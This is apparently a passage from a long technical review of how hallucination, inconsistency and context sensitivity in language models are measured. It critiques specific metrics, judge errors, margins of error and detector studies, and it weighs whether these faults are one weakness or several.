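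The prompts differed in more than wording. Some included worked examples, which are context, and the misleading prompt about the capital of Switzerland included a wrong suggestion from the user, "which I think is Geneva". PS therefore mixes inconsistency with context sensitivity. The average hallucination rate was 38.3% with vague prompts and 18.1% with step-by-step prompts, but the published example of a step-by-step prompt states that the capital is Bern. If the other step-by-step prompts also included the answer, the lower rate is only weak evidence that reasoning helps.

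The paper also contradicts itself. It gives LLaMA 2's rate on the HallucinationEval benchmark as 34.6% in one table and 27.6% in another. It reports rates for GPT-4 too, although it lists not having evaluated that model as a limitation. The formulas deserve more attention than the figures, but they also have a problem.

### When only the combination matters

Suppose Model G hallucinates on 10% of questions with prompt 1 and 30% with prompt 2, while Model H does the reverse. PS is 0.10 for both models and MV is 0.10 for both prompts, so all the scores are above the published cut-offs. Under the framework, these scores would mean that the model and the prompt both contribute. But both models and both prompts average 20%, so changing only the model or only the prompt makes no difference on average. The hallucination rate depends on the combination of model and prompt, which statisticians call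 an interaction.

| What matters | G, prompt 1 | G, prompt 2 | H, prompt 1 | H, prompt 2 | PS | MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 10% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model only | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model and prompt, separately | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Combination only | 10% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

PS and MV are identical in the bottom two rows, but the right decisions differ. When model and prompt matter separately, Model G is better with either prompt, and prompt 1 is better with either model. When only the combination matters, the better prompt depends on the model.

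Anh-Hoang and colleagues do have a measure of interaction, the Joint Attribution Score (JAS):

JAS = (1/nm) ΣΣ [H(pᵢ, Mⱼ) − H̄(Mⱼ)] [H(pᵢ, Mⱼ) − H̄(pᵢ)] / (σ_P σ_M).

The sums run over all prompts and models, and σ_P and σ_M are the standard deviations of the rates across prompts and across models. Each rate is the sum of the overall mean, a prompt effect, a model effect and an interaction. The left bracket equals the prompt effect plus the interaction, and the right bracket equals the model effect plus the interaction. If every model receives every prompt, all terms in the product of the brackets average to zero except the squared interaction.

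JAS can therefore tell the bottom two rows apart, because its numerator is 0 when model and prompt matter separately and 0.01 when only the combination matters. However, Anh-Hoang and colleagues interpret a positive score to mean that some combinations amplify hallucinations. A square can't be negative, so combinations that reduce hallucinations also make the score positive, as do chance differences. It is also unclear whether σ_P and σ_M are the standard deviations of the averages or of all four rates. If they are those of the averages, both are zero in the bottom row and the score is undefined. If they are those of all four rates, the bottom row's score is 1.

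It would be simpler to report what share of the variation in the grid comes from the model, the prompt and their interaction. The model and prompt each account for half when they matter separately, while the interaction accounts for all of it when only the combination matters. Real interactions are rarely that extreme, but they can be larger than the effect of the prompt. In tests of judge models, *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 1.2% of the variation in scores to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to its interaction with the choice of judge. On mathematics tasks, the interaction accounted for 29.7%, more than the choice of judge alone (22.2%).

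### Which questions lead to hallucinations?

A hallucination rate also depends on the mix of questions, as Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis*. Suppose model A hallucinates on 10% of questions about common subjects and 50% of questions about rare ones, while model B hallucinates on 20% and 30%. If 80% of the questions are about common subjects, A's overall rate is 18% and B's is 22%. If 80% are about rare subjects, A's rate is 42% and B's is 28%, so the ranking reverses with no change in either model.

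Their solution is logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of a hallucination depends on several features of a question at once:

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + Σ βᵢrᵢ + Σ γⱼcⱼ)).

Each r is a suspected risk factor, such as how rarely the subject appears in text, and each c is another feature the researchers want to hold constant. Increasing rᵢ by one multiplies the odds of a hallucination by e^βᵢ. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. Doubling those odds to 0.5 raises the chance to 33%, not 40%. The published formula lacks the minus sign, and the paper's text applies the multiplier to the probability instead of the odds.

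Du, Wang and colleagues used three tasks: explaining rarely mentioned terms, solving logic puzzles, and reasoning from false statements such as "Insulator can conduct electricity". Models hallucinated more about rarer subjects and in puzzles with more statements. They also did worse when instructed to accept claims that ordinary text would contradict. The researchers counted any output that violated the instructions as a hallucination, so some of these errors would count only as failures of reasoning under a narrower definition.

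In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. A language model checked each question for 17 features, such as negation or a lack of specificity. GPT-4o then answered six paraphrases of each question. The researchers labelled a question "safe" if none of the answers was a hallucination, "borderline" if one to three were, and "risky" if at least four were.

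Lack of specificity in a question multiplied the odds of a riskier label by 2.38, which would raise a 20% chance to 37%. Complex clauses multiplied the odds by 1.76 and negation by 1.36, while rare words, which often confuse people, multiplied them by only 1.10. If the question was answerable as written, the odds fell to a third. These figures do not adjust for the dataset, so vague questions may look riskier partly because they are more common in difficult datasets. Still, the main effects kept the same direction when the researchers left out each dataset in turn.

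These are mostly associations, which don't prove that rewriting a question would help. Watson and colleagues found enough otherwise similar questions with and without the feature to estimate an effect only for specificity and clause complexity. Overlapping features can also produce puzzling results. Complex clauses raised the odds, but a larger number of clauses lowered them, multiplying them by 0.77 for each step on the scale used.

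Watson and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, so their results can't separate what makes a question difficult for any model from what makes it difficult for GPT-4o. Separating the two would require fitting the same regression to several models and comparing them on questions with the same features, as Du, Wang and colleagues propose.

### How much of a difference is chance?

Suppose a model hallucinates on 20% of 200 questions, each asked once. The 95% margin of error is

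1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200),

or about 5.5 percentage points, so the rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 14.5% to 25.5%. If two models with rates near 20% each answered a different set of 200 questions, they would have to differ by about 8 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this figure, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

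Asking each question again helps less than it might seem. Some questions are harder than others, so part of the error comes from which ones the evaluator happened to choose, and repetition can't remove that part. If B is the variance between questions, W is the variance between runs of the same question, N is the number of questions and R is the number of runs, the variance of the measured rate is

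B/N + W/(NR).

Adding questions reduces both terms, while adding runs reduces only the right-hand term. In the table, three quarters of the variance is assumed to be between questions.

| Design | Total answers | Margin for similar questions | Margin for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, one run | 200 | 5.5 points | 2.8 points |
| 200 questions, four runs | 800 | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |
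| 200 questions, unlimited runs | Unlimited | 4.8 points | 0 |
| 800 questions, one run | 800 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |

Asking 800 different questions once each nearly halves the margin of error for similar questions, while asking the original 200 four times each gives the same number of answers but hardly changes the margin. The assumed share of variance between questions, three quarters, is within the range of 59% to 95% that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found for models on a coding benchmark. With shares in that range, unlimited repetition would reduce a 5.5-point margin to between 4.3 and 5.4 points.

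The right-hand column applies only to claims about the benchmark itself. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the benchmark's own questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Most readers probably want to know about generalized accuracy, since their own questions won't be in the benchmark.

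Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring inconsistency, because average scores can hide it. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes a set of models that averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks. On the first, which used tables of data about penguins, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the second, which involved judging logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question, but the questions differed less in difficulty.

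Chance also affects Prompt Sensitivity (PS). Suppose a model's true hallucination rate is 25% under each of five prompts, and an evaluator tests each prompt once on a different set of 100 questions. The measured rates will differ by chance, giving an average PS of about 0.03 even though the prompts have no effect. Using the same questions for every prompt reduces this error, but any difference between runs still raises the score.

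### Splitting the uncertainty among more causes

The same arithmetic works for prompts and judge models. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) divides the uncertainty in an average score among questions, prompts, models or judges, temperature, repeated runs and interactions. On 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty. Another 29.1% came from differences between judges that depended on the response or on the wording of the judges' instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that has an answer key and needs no judge, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty and everything involving the prompt for 2.7%. Individual answers may still have changed with the prompt, because such changes can cancel out in an average,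 as in prompt multiplicity.

One faulty prompt can also dominate the result. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't include the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off before they reached an answer. If he had included it and counted those responses as wrong, the share attributed to differences between prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%. Evaluators should read some of the responses before concluding that a model is sensitive to prompts.

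Collecting more data can make the reported margins of error more misleading if all of it comes from one judge and one prompt. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, Messing calculated 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts, because the extra comparisons had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and prompt. Some leaderboards leave out even more, counting only the variation between repeated runs of a fixed set of tasks. On one of them, Terminal-Bench 2.0, such intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained clearly separate after Messing included the other sources of error.

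His analysis does not measure whether a judge favours a particular model. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, does this with 350,000 judgments, in which nine judge models scored the answers of dozens of systems three times each. The error in comparing systems is

σ²(si)/nᵢ + σ²(sj)/nⱼ + σ²(sij)/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²(e)/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ),

where s stands for the system, i for the question, j for the judge and e for random variation between runs, and each n is the number of questions, judges or runs. The term σ²(sj)/nⱼ represents judges favouring particular systems. It does not contain the number of questions, so an evaluator with one judge cannot remove this error by adding questions.

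Anand expresses the limit as a reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between systems. By convention, 0.8 is acceptable. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.798 even with unlimited questions. The limit fell to 0.600 if the pool of judges included a deliberately weak one and other unusual choices. Without these judges, the limit was between 0.829 and 0.929 on the other three sets of questions. When the judge compared two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. These benchmarks measure general quality, but a judge could also be lenient toward one model's false claims.

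A caching fault nearly invalidated Anand's measurement of randomness. The service through which Anand called the judges stored their responses and initially returned an identical copy in 99.8% of repeated cases, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. The same fault would give any model a self-consistency of 1 on repeated prompts, so evaluators need to check that each run produces a new answer.

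### Errors by the judge, the paraphraser and the answer key

Using several judges reduces the errors on which they disagree, but not the ones they share. Suppose the true hallucination rate is 5%, and the judges detect 90% of hallucinations but also flag 5% of correct answers. The measured rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 9.3%, nearly double the true rate. For a model with a true rate of 20%, the measured rate is 22%. The overestimate is larger for models that hallucinate less because they give more correct answers that the judges can wrongly flag. If people grade a sample of the answers, the evaluator can estimate both of the judges' error rates and correct the measured rate.

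A judge's errors can also make a model that is right every time seem inconsistent. Bang and colleagues' judge was about 96% accurate on short answers. If a judge with that accuracy graded ten answers to each question and made its mistakes independently, it would misgrade at least one answer on about a third of questions. Judges do vary from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in the scores from two small OpenAI models came from repeated scoring of the same questions.

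Combining a judge with other measures does not necessarily reduce the judge's influence. Watson and colleagues classified answers as hallucinations using a weighted score with a threshold of 0.5. The judge's yes-or-no verdict had a weight of 0.6, and two measures of text similarity had weights of 0.3 and 0.1. The similarity measures can add at most 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the judge's verdict always determines the classification.

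Paraphrases cause a similar problem. "Which African country has the most people?" and "Which African country is the largest?" look alike, but the answers are Nigeria and Algeria. A model that answers both correctly would appear inconsistent if an evaluator treated them as the same question. If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning, about 40% of questions with ten paraphrases will have at least one that does. Watson and colleagues kept only paraphrases that scored at least 0.85 on a similarity measure, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the right answer stays the same.

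The reference answers may also be flawed. Norman and colleagues worked with a political consultant to write questions and answers about voting, but wrote their medical questions themselves and asked a physician only for plausible diagnoses. They concluded that a hallucination rate is valid only if experts take part from the beginning. Otherwise, a model may lose marks for disagreeing with a poor reference answer to a badly written question.

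### Is prompt sensitivity mostly a grading error?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid grading. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, using each model's most likely output. On multiple-choice questions, the usual grading method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. On open questions, a grading program may reject a correct answer because its format is unexpected.

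On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark, the grading method greatly affected how much accuracy varied between templates. With the usual method, the accuracy of one model, Gemma-2, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a judge model graded the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, and the ranking of the models became much more stable. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results without a judge model.

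This is strong evidence that rigid grading exaggerates changes in average accuracy. It also weakens the multiple-choice results of Ganesh and colleagues, who selected each model's answer by comparing the probabilities of the options. But it does not show that models answer individual questions consistently. Human graders checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the grade stayed the same on only 73% of them, which means that changing the template made a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, on more than a quarter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the grade stayed the same on 52%. Hua and colleagues nevertheless interpret these figures as high agreement. Faghih and colleagues also found many changes between right and wrong in free-text answers, so rigid grading cannot explain all such changes.

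*JudgeSense* (2026) also objects that replacing a rigid program with a judge moves part of the problem to the judge, which may be sensitive to the wording of its instructions. Hua and colleagues repeated one benchmark with a second judge and got almost the same accuracies. However, the apparent sensitivity of Gemini 2.0 Flash depended on the judge. Its standard deviation across templates was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded its answers and 2.0 points when Gemini graded its own.

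### A test that separates wording, context and chance

An evaluator has to vary each of these causes on the same questions to tell them apart. Suppose the evaluator prepares four wordings of every question and four contexts. One context has no added text, and the other three each add a different neutral sentence that passes checks like those for C3's prefixes. The model answers each of the 16 combinations twice, in separate conversations, which makes 32 answers per question, or 6,400 for 200 questions. The evaluator then groups the answers by meaning and counts how often two answers to the same question disagree. The percentages below are hypothetical.

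| Pairs of answers | Disagreement | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording, same context | 10% | Chance |
| Different wording, same context | 25% | Chance, wording, combination |
| Same wording, different context | 14% | Chance, context, combination |
| Different wording, different context | 27% | Chance, wording, context, combination |

Subtraction gives the size of each effect. Wording adds 27 − 14 = 13 percentage points, and context adds 27 − 25 = 2. Chance adds 10, and the remaining 2 come from particular combinations of wording and context. In this example, the model is inconsistent but hardly context-sensitive. Each combination needs at least two runs, because the evaluator cannot tell the combination's effect from chance with only one.

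The evaluator also grades the answers and reports the rates of hallucination and abstention for each wording and context, because an error the model repeats in every answer does not increase the disagreement. To calculate margins of error, the evaluator should resample whole questions rather than single answers, because the 32 answers to one question are not independent.

Relevant context needs a separate test. The model would answer the same questions with a document that supplies new information and with one that contains an error. The instructions would state which source to trust, and the evaluator would count how often the model responds correctly to each document.

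Giving the full test to several models would also show interactions between model and prompt, including the reversal between Models G and H. The cost grows quickly, so Messing recommends a small pilot that includes every factor. If a pilot on 30 questions gave the percentages in the table, the evaluator could use fewer neutral contexts and spend the rest of the budget on more questions.

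## Are these separate dimensions or signs of one weakness?

Hallucination, inconsistency and context sensitivity could all result from a lack of knowledge. A model that doesn't know the answer to a question has to guess. Its guesses will usually be wrong, they will change from run to run, and an irrelevant sentence in the prompt can shift them. If this explained all three faults, an evaluator could measure one and infer the others, but if a model can have one without the others, each needs its own test.

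### The case for one weakness

Consistency measures such as semantic entropy and C3 predict which answers are right, as their AUROCs show. Wu and colleagues also report that C3's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.624 for biographies and 0.642 for short factual questions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. In the Llama and Mistral families, C3 generally predicted correctness better for larger models.

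Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors were the main kind of error on their questions, because semantic entropy did better than a classifier at detecting errors. Semantic entropy can detect only arbitrary errors, while the classifier could in principle have detected other kinds too. This is suggestive, but the classifier may have been bad at detecting errors of every kind.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* retested questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly, using paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings. At least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the errors, while for 36% every answer was wrong. In the other 2%, the model was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once. With an added instruction that invited the reply "I don't know", the always-wrong share fell to 4% and the uncertain share rose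 to 32%.

This fits the idea of one weakness, because most of the errors that no rewording corrected seem to come from gaps in knowledge rather than firmly learned falsehoods. However, a single "I don't know" among dozens of replies was enough to count a model as uncertain about a question, so the models may still have given confident wrong answers most of the time. The 62% is similarly generous, because among the questions that some variation corrected, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. A model guessing among a handful of plausible answers might do as well.

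### The case for separate faults

Persistent errors are the clearest evidence against a single weakness, because a model that has learned a myth is both wrong and stable. Correct answers can also be unstable. Wu and colleagues divided questions into four groups by whether their accuracy and C3, averaged over 16 models, were above or below the median. They call questions with high accuracy and low C3 "brittle", and those with low accuracy and high C3 "biased". Many of the coding problems were brittle, and many of the statistics questions were biased.

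The biased group is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that guesses can also have a high C3, so some of the answers in this group may just be guesses. Measurement error would also put some questions in the wrong group.

A right answer doesn't always depend on the relevant knowledge. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between two candidate answers and also answered separate questions about the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that supported the right one. When one DeepSeek configuration chose the right candidate, it answered both separate questions correctly only 62% of the time.

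Comparing models gives a more direct test. If one weakness caused both errors and inconsistency, more accurate models should have lower ambiguity, and the correlation between accuracy and ambiguity should be close to −1. The correlations in the table are calculated from the results Ganesh and colleagues published for each model.

| Benchmark | Models | Range of accuracy | Correlation of accuracy with ambiguity |
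|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 16 | 20–39% | 0.01 |
| Med-HALT | 16 | 28–40% | 0.09 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 16 | 30–53% | 0.47 |
| FEVER | 14 | 50–82% | 0.00 |
| CommonsenseQA | 14 | 25–78% | −0.97 |
| TrueFalse | 14 | 49–93% | −0.99 |

The prediction holds on CommonsenseQA and TrueFalse and fails on the other four. With so few models, only correlations beyond about ±0.5 are unlikely to be random, so even the 0.47 may be due to chance.

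The two strong correlations come largely from a gap between two groups of models. On both benchmarks, eight older models did little better than guessing, while six Llama models were far more accurate. High accuracy also limits how high ambiguity can be. On Med-HALT, the same six Llama models were more accurate than the rest but no more stable. Their average ambiguity was 55%, compared with 51% for the other ten.

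### Do detectors find errors or inconsistency?

Ganesh and colleagues argue that hallucination detectors find inconsistency rather than errors. They tested four detectors, called perplexity, entropy, surprisal and SelfCheck, on 16 models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording of the chosen option is under the model, and entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the options. Surprisal compares the model's internal representation of the question with its representation of the question plus the answer. For SelfCheck, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes".

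For each model, they averaged a detector's scores over the right answers and over the wrong ones. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences within the resulting 16 pairs of averages tended to go in one direction. They did the same for consistent and inconsistent answers. The table gives the p-values, each of which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is significant.

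| Comparison | Perplexity | Entropy | Surprisal | SelfCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: right or wrong | 0.899 | 0.063 | 0.782 | 0.065 |
| TruthfulQA: consistent or not | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.025 | <0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR: right or wrong | 0.039 | <0.001 | 0.231 | 0.001 |
| Wiki-FACTOR: consistent or not | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.058 |
| Med-HALT: right or wrong | <0.001 | 0.404 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
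| Med-HALT: consistent or not | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 | <0.001 |

Eleven of the 12 results for consistency are significant, but so are six of the 12 for correctness. Chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result in 12 on average, so the detectors' scores were probably somewhat related to correctness on Wiki-FACTOR and Med-HALT. The claim that detectors find consistency and not correctness fits all four detectors only on TruthfulQA.

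The p-values are also a poor guide to how well a detector works. If a detector's average score were slightly higher for wrong answers in all 16 models, the p-value would be 0.00003, even if its AUROC were barely above 0.5. A detector that scored right answers slightly higher in all 16 would get the same p-value. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may hide some predictive power. They say they wanted only to show which property the detectors align with, but that would still have required comparing the sizes of the two effects directly.

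When Ganesh and colleagues repeated the test with a consistency threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the p-values for correctness changed, and only four of the 12 were significant. These values should have stayed the same, because the threshold doesn't affect whether an answer is right. Until someone explains the change, the exact p-values deserve little weight.

### When consistency predicts correctness

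None of the four detectors compares repeated answers, so these results don't contradict the AUROCs for semantic entropy and C3. A simplified calculation shows why consistency can predict correctness well on one benchmark and badly on another. Suppose every answer is either stable or unstable, and a detector gives all stable answers the same high score and all unstable answers the same low one. If w is the share of wrong answers that are unstable, and r is the share of right answers that are unstable, then

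AUROC = 0.5 + (w − r)/2.

| Hypothetical benchmark | Wrong answers that are unstable | Right answers that are unstable | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
| A mixture | 60% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Common misconceptions | 20% | 20% | 0.50 |

Consistency is a good predictor of correctness if a model's errors are mostly guesses, because wrong answers are then much less stable than right ones. It is useless if the errors are mostly misconceptions, which are about as stable as right answers. If right answers were less stable than wrong ones, higher consistency would indicate that an answer was more likely to be wrong.

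By this formula, C3's AUROC of 0.917 on arithmetic corresponds to a gap of 83 percentage points between w and r, and its 0.597 on statistics to a gap of only 19. Real scores take more than two values, so these gaps are rough, but the small gap on statistics fits the cluster of consistently wrong answers that Wu and colleagues found there. It also makes sense that the detectors did worst at finding errors on TruthfulQA, which was designed around misconceptions. An evaluator can't tell from consistency alone which situation applies, so someone has to grade a sample of the answers before using consistency as a sign of correctness.

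### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinations by whether the model's parameters encode the right answer and how much certainty the model shows in the wrong one.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the right answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Does not know it | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

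One study tested small Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on trivia questions and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Each model answered every question six times after seeing three worked examples. A model counted as knowing the answer if all six replies were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. Fewer than 6% of the questions fell in between.

They then asked the known questions again with only one worked example and a different introduction, such as an instruction to be truthful. With ordinary introductions like this, 4% to 12% of the known answers became wrong. For example, Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful.

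Simhi and colleagues used three measures to decide which of these errors were certain, including semantic entropy and the probability of the answer's first token. They set the threshold for each measure where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions counted as certain, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The share of all hallucinations that were certain could be different. For Mistral on Natural Questions, about 9% of known answers became wrong with realistic prompts. Between 20% and 40% of those errors were certain, so certain errors affected roughly 2% to 4% of the known answers.

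The distinction between known and unknown answers seems to reflect a difference inside the models. When Simhi and colleagues shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with right answers, they corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions but only 5–7% on unknown ones. Most of the errors on known questions still remained, so the evidence that the model "knew" those answers comes mainly from the six earlier replies.

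These confident errors are hard to explain with a single weakness. When semantic entropy is low, the model gives nearly the same wrong answer each time it receives the prompt, yet it gave the right answer six times out of six with a different introduction. A test that only repeats the prompt would therefore show high self-consistency but not the context sensitivity. Confident errors recurred across prompts more often than other errors, but usually fewer than half of those from one prompt reappeared with another.

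The models in these experiments date from 2024, but newer ones also make confident errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and other models usually stated less confidence in hallucinated answers than in right ones, but their confidence often remained high and did not reliably separate the two. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a different task, judging whether text contains hallucinations. Mistakes by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol were most common at the highest level of confidence. Another model, clef, had a confidence of 0.9 or more in only 10% of its mistakes, so the problem varies between models.

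### How a guess becomes a fixed error

A model's certainty can also change within a single response. Suppose a model writes a biography of an obscure composer and gives four possible birth years similar probabilities. It samples 1962, and that year becomes part of the text from which it computes the next words. It may then write with near certainty that she turned 18 in 1980, even though the birth year was a guess. Researchers call this snowballing.

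Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studies snowballing by comparing a model M with a stronger reference model O. For each possible next piece of text x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = ln P_M(x) − ln P_O(x).

Averaged over M's own probabilities, its square splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ).

The average disagreement E[δ] equals the average surprisal of M's choices under the reference model minus M's entropy. Chakrabarti calls the variance of δ "risk" and argues that it cannot be inferred from M's entropy, because entropy appears only in the average. The algebra is correct but doesn't prove this, since two quantities can rise and fall together without appearing in the same term.

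The experiments are therefore more important than the formula. Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models write long answers, and Claude checked each claim by searching the web. At the start of an unsupported claim, M's entropy, the average disagreement and the variance all rose. Entropy fell by half within one token (a word or part of a word), while the other two took three to five tokens. The uncertainty that M could report therefore faded faster than its disagreement with the stronger model, although the difference was only a few tokens, which is short compared with a claim.

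Unsupported claims also tended to follow each other. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. Part of this difference is arithmetic. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74% of the time, so its ratio could not exceed 1.35. For the larger model, that rate was 29%, so its ratio could go much higher. Difficult parts of a topic could also produce runs of unsupported claims without one error causing the next.

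Chakrabarti's statement that bigger models are less reliable goes too far. On LongFact++, a set of open-ended prompts, the rate of unsupported claims rose more over a response in the largest Qwen3 model than in the smallest, but it remained far lower. The largest model's rate rose by 153%, from 11% to roughly 28%, while the smallest model's rose by 14%, from 63% to roughly 72%.

Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy, which some detectors use to measure a model's uncertainty, was 28–34% lower for later unsupported claims in a run than for the first one. This held in all four models tested. A detector with a fixed threshold would therefore miss more of the later errors, which outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one overall (10,900 against 2,858), though only by about two to one in the 8-billion-parameter model. But this comparison covers only unsupported claims. If semantic entropy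 also falls for supported claims later in a response, the detector might still rank right and wrong claims equally well. Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors to future work.

In a further experiment, Chakrabarti changed the models' probabilities to reduce the variance while keeping the average disagreement fixed. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35–74% in six models from three families, which is good evidence that later errors depend on how the model continues after the initial one. But the method also makes a model less likely to generate text that is unusually improbable under the stronger model, so part of the improvement may come from the stronger model's knowledge.

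Snowballing connects all three faults. A model that lacks a fact guesses, the guess becomes part of the context, and because of it the model makes further false statements with little uncertainty. The measurements can still give different results. If an evaluator asks for the whole biography again, the birth year will probably change, but if the evaluator keeps the opening and regenerates only the later sentences, the same error may return every time. A shared cause therefore doesn't make one measurement a substitute for the others.

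### What would settle the question

Researchers need to measure all three faults on the same questions and models. Wu and colleagues already have much of the data from their comparison of C3 with repeated sampling and paraphrasing. Their main results relate each measure to correctness, but how the measures relate to one another also matters here. Anyone who reused the data would first have to explain the oddly regular paraphrasing results.

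Researchers need to calculate the correlations both within and between models. Those within a model show whether the questions on which it hallucinates are also the ones on which its answers change, while those between models show whether the models that hallucinate most are also the least stable. The two results can differ. If developers reduce every fault with each new generation, hallucination, inconsistency and context sensitivity will fall together across models, even if they affect different questions within each one.

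Researchers have to hold accuracy constant, for example by comparing models that get the same share of questions right. Otherwise, a correlation may only reflect the limit that high accuracy puts on ambiguity. The comparison also requires questions on which models can abstain. If a model has to answer everything, its hallucination rate is 100% minus its accuracy, so hallucination rates don't vary among models with equal accuracy and can't be correlated with anything else.

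Factor analysis could then test how many underlying traits explain the correlations. It estimates how strongly each measure depends on a small number of unobserved factors. Three measures are too few to test whether one factor is enough, because a single factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations exactly. Two measures of each fault, such as repeated prompts and paraphrases for inconsistency, would be enough. A single factor would then have to account for the 15 correlations among six measures with only six estimated strengths.

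Random error can make one trait look like several. If half of the variance in each of two measures is noise, they will correlate at only 0.5 even if they measure the same trait. Researchers can estimate the noise by splitting the repeated runs in half and comparing the two halves, then correct for it.

They should also analyse obscure facts and common misconceptions separately. Existing evidence suggests that the three faults will be closely related on obscure facts, where models mostly guess, and much less so on misconceptions, where wrong answers can be as stable as right ones. If so, the number of dimensions depends partly on the questions, and a benchmark that mixes the two types could support either a single weakness or separate dimensions.

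## Should the results be combined into one risk score?

A company that can deploy only one chatbot needs a single ranking, and separate results for hallucination, inconsistency and context sensitivity may not provide one. If one model hallucinates less and another is more consistent, the company has to decide which difference matters more. With a composite score, it makes that decision by assigning explicit weights. Without one, it still has to weigh the results, but will probably do so informally and without recording how.

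A profile, which keeps the results separate, is more useful to anyone trying to fix the faults. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval made more answers consistently correct but made some less stable. A developer who compared only composite scores from before and after adding retrieval could not tell that both changes had happened.

### How weights decide the ranking

Suppose an evaluator tests two models, J and K, and scores each by a weighted average of its failure rates, so a lower score is better.

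| Model | Hallucination | Inconsistency | Unwanted context sensitivity | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5% | 40% | 10% | 18.3 | 13 |
| K | 20% | 10% | 10% | 13.3 | 16 |

J is 15 points better than K on hallucination but 30 points worse on inconsistency. Equal weights therefore favour K, and J ranks higher only when hallucination has more than twice the weight of inconsistency. An evaluator could publish this two-to-one threshold instead of a ranking. The company would then only have to decide whether a point of hallucination is more than twice as bad for its users as a point of inconsistency.

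The ranking also depends on how the evaluator measured each fault. Suppose the inconsistency figures are ambiguity over ten wordings, and every wording has the same independent chance of changing an answer. With 50 wordings, J's ambiguity would rise from 40% to 92% and K's from 10% to 41%. The weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would then give J a score of 23.4 and K a score of 22.2, so K would rank ahead of J although neither model had changed. It therefore makes sense to choose weights only after fixing the number of wordings.

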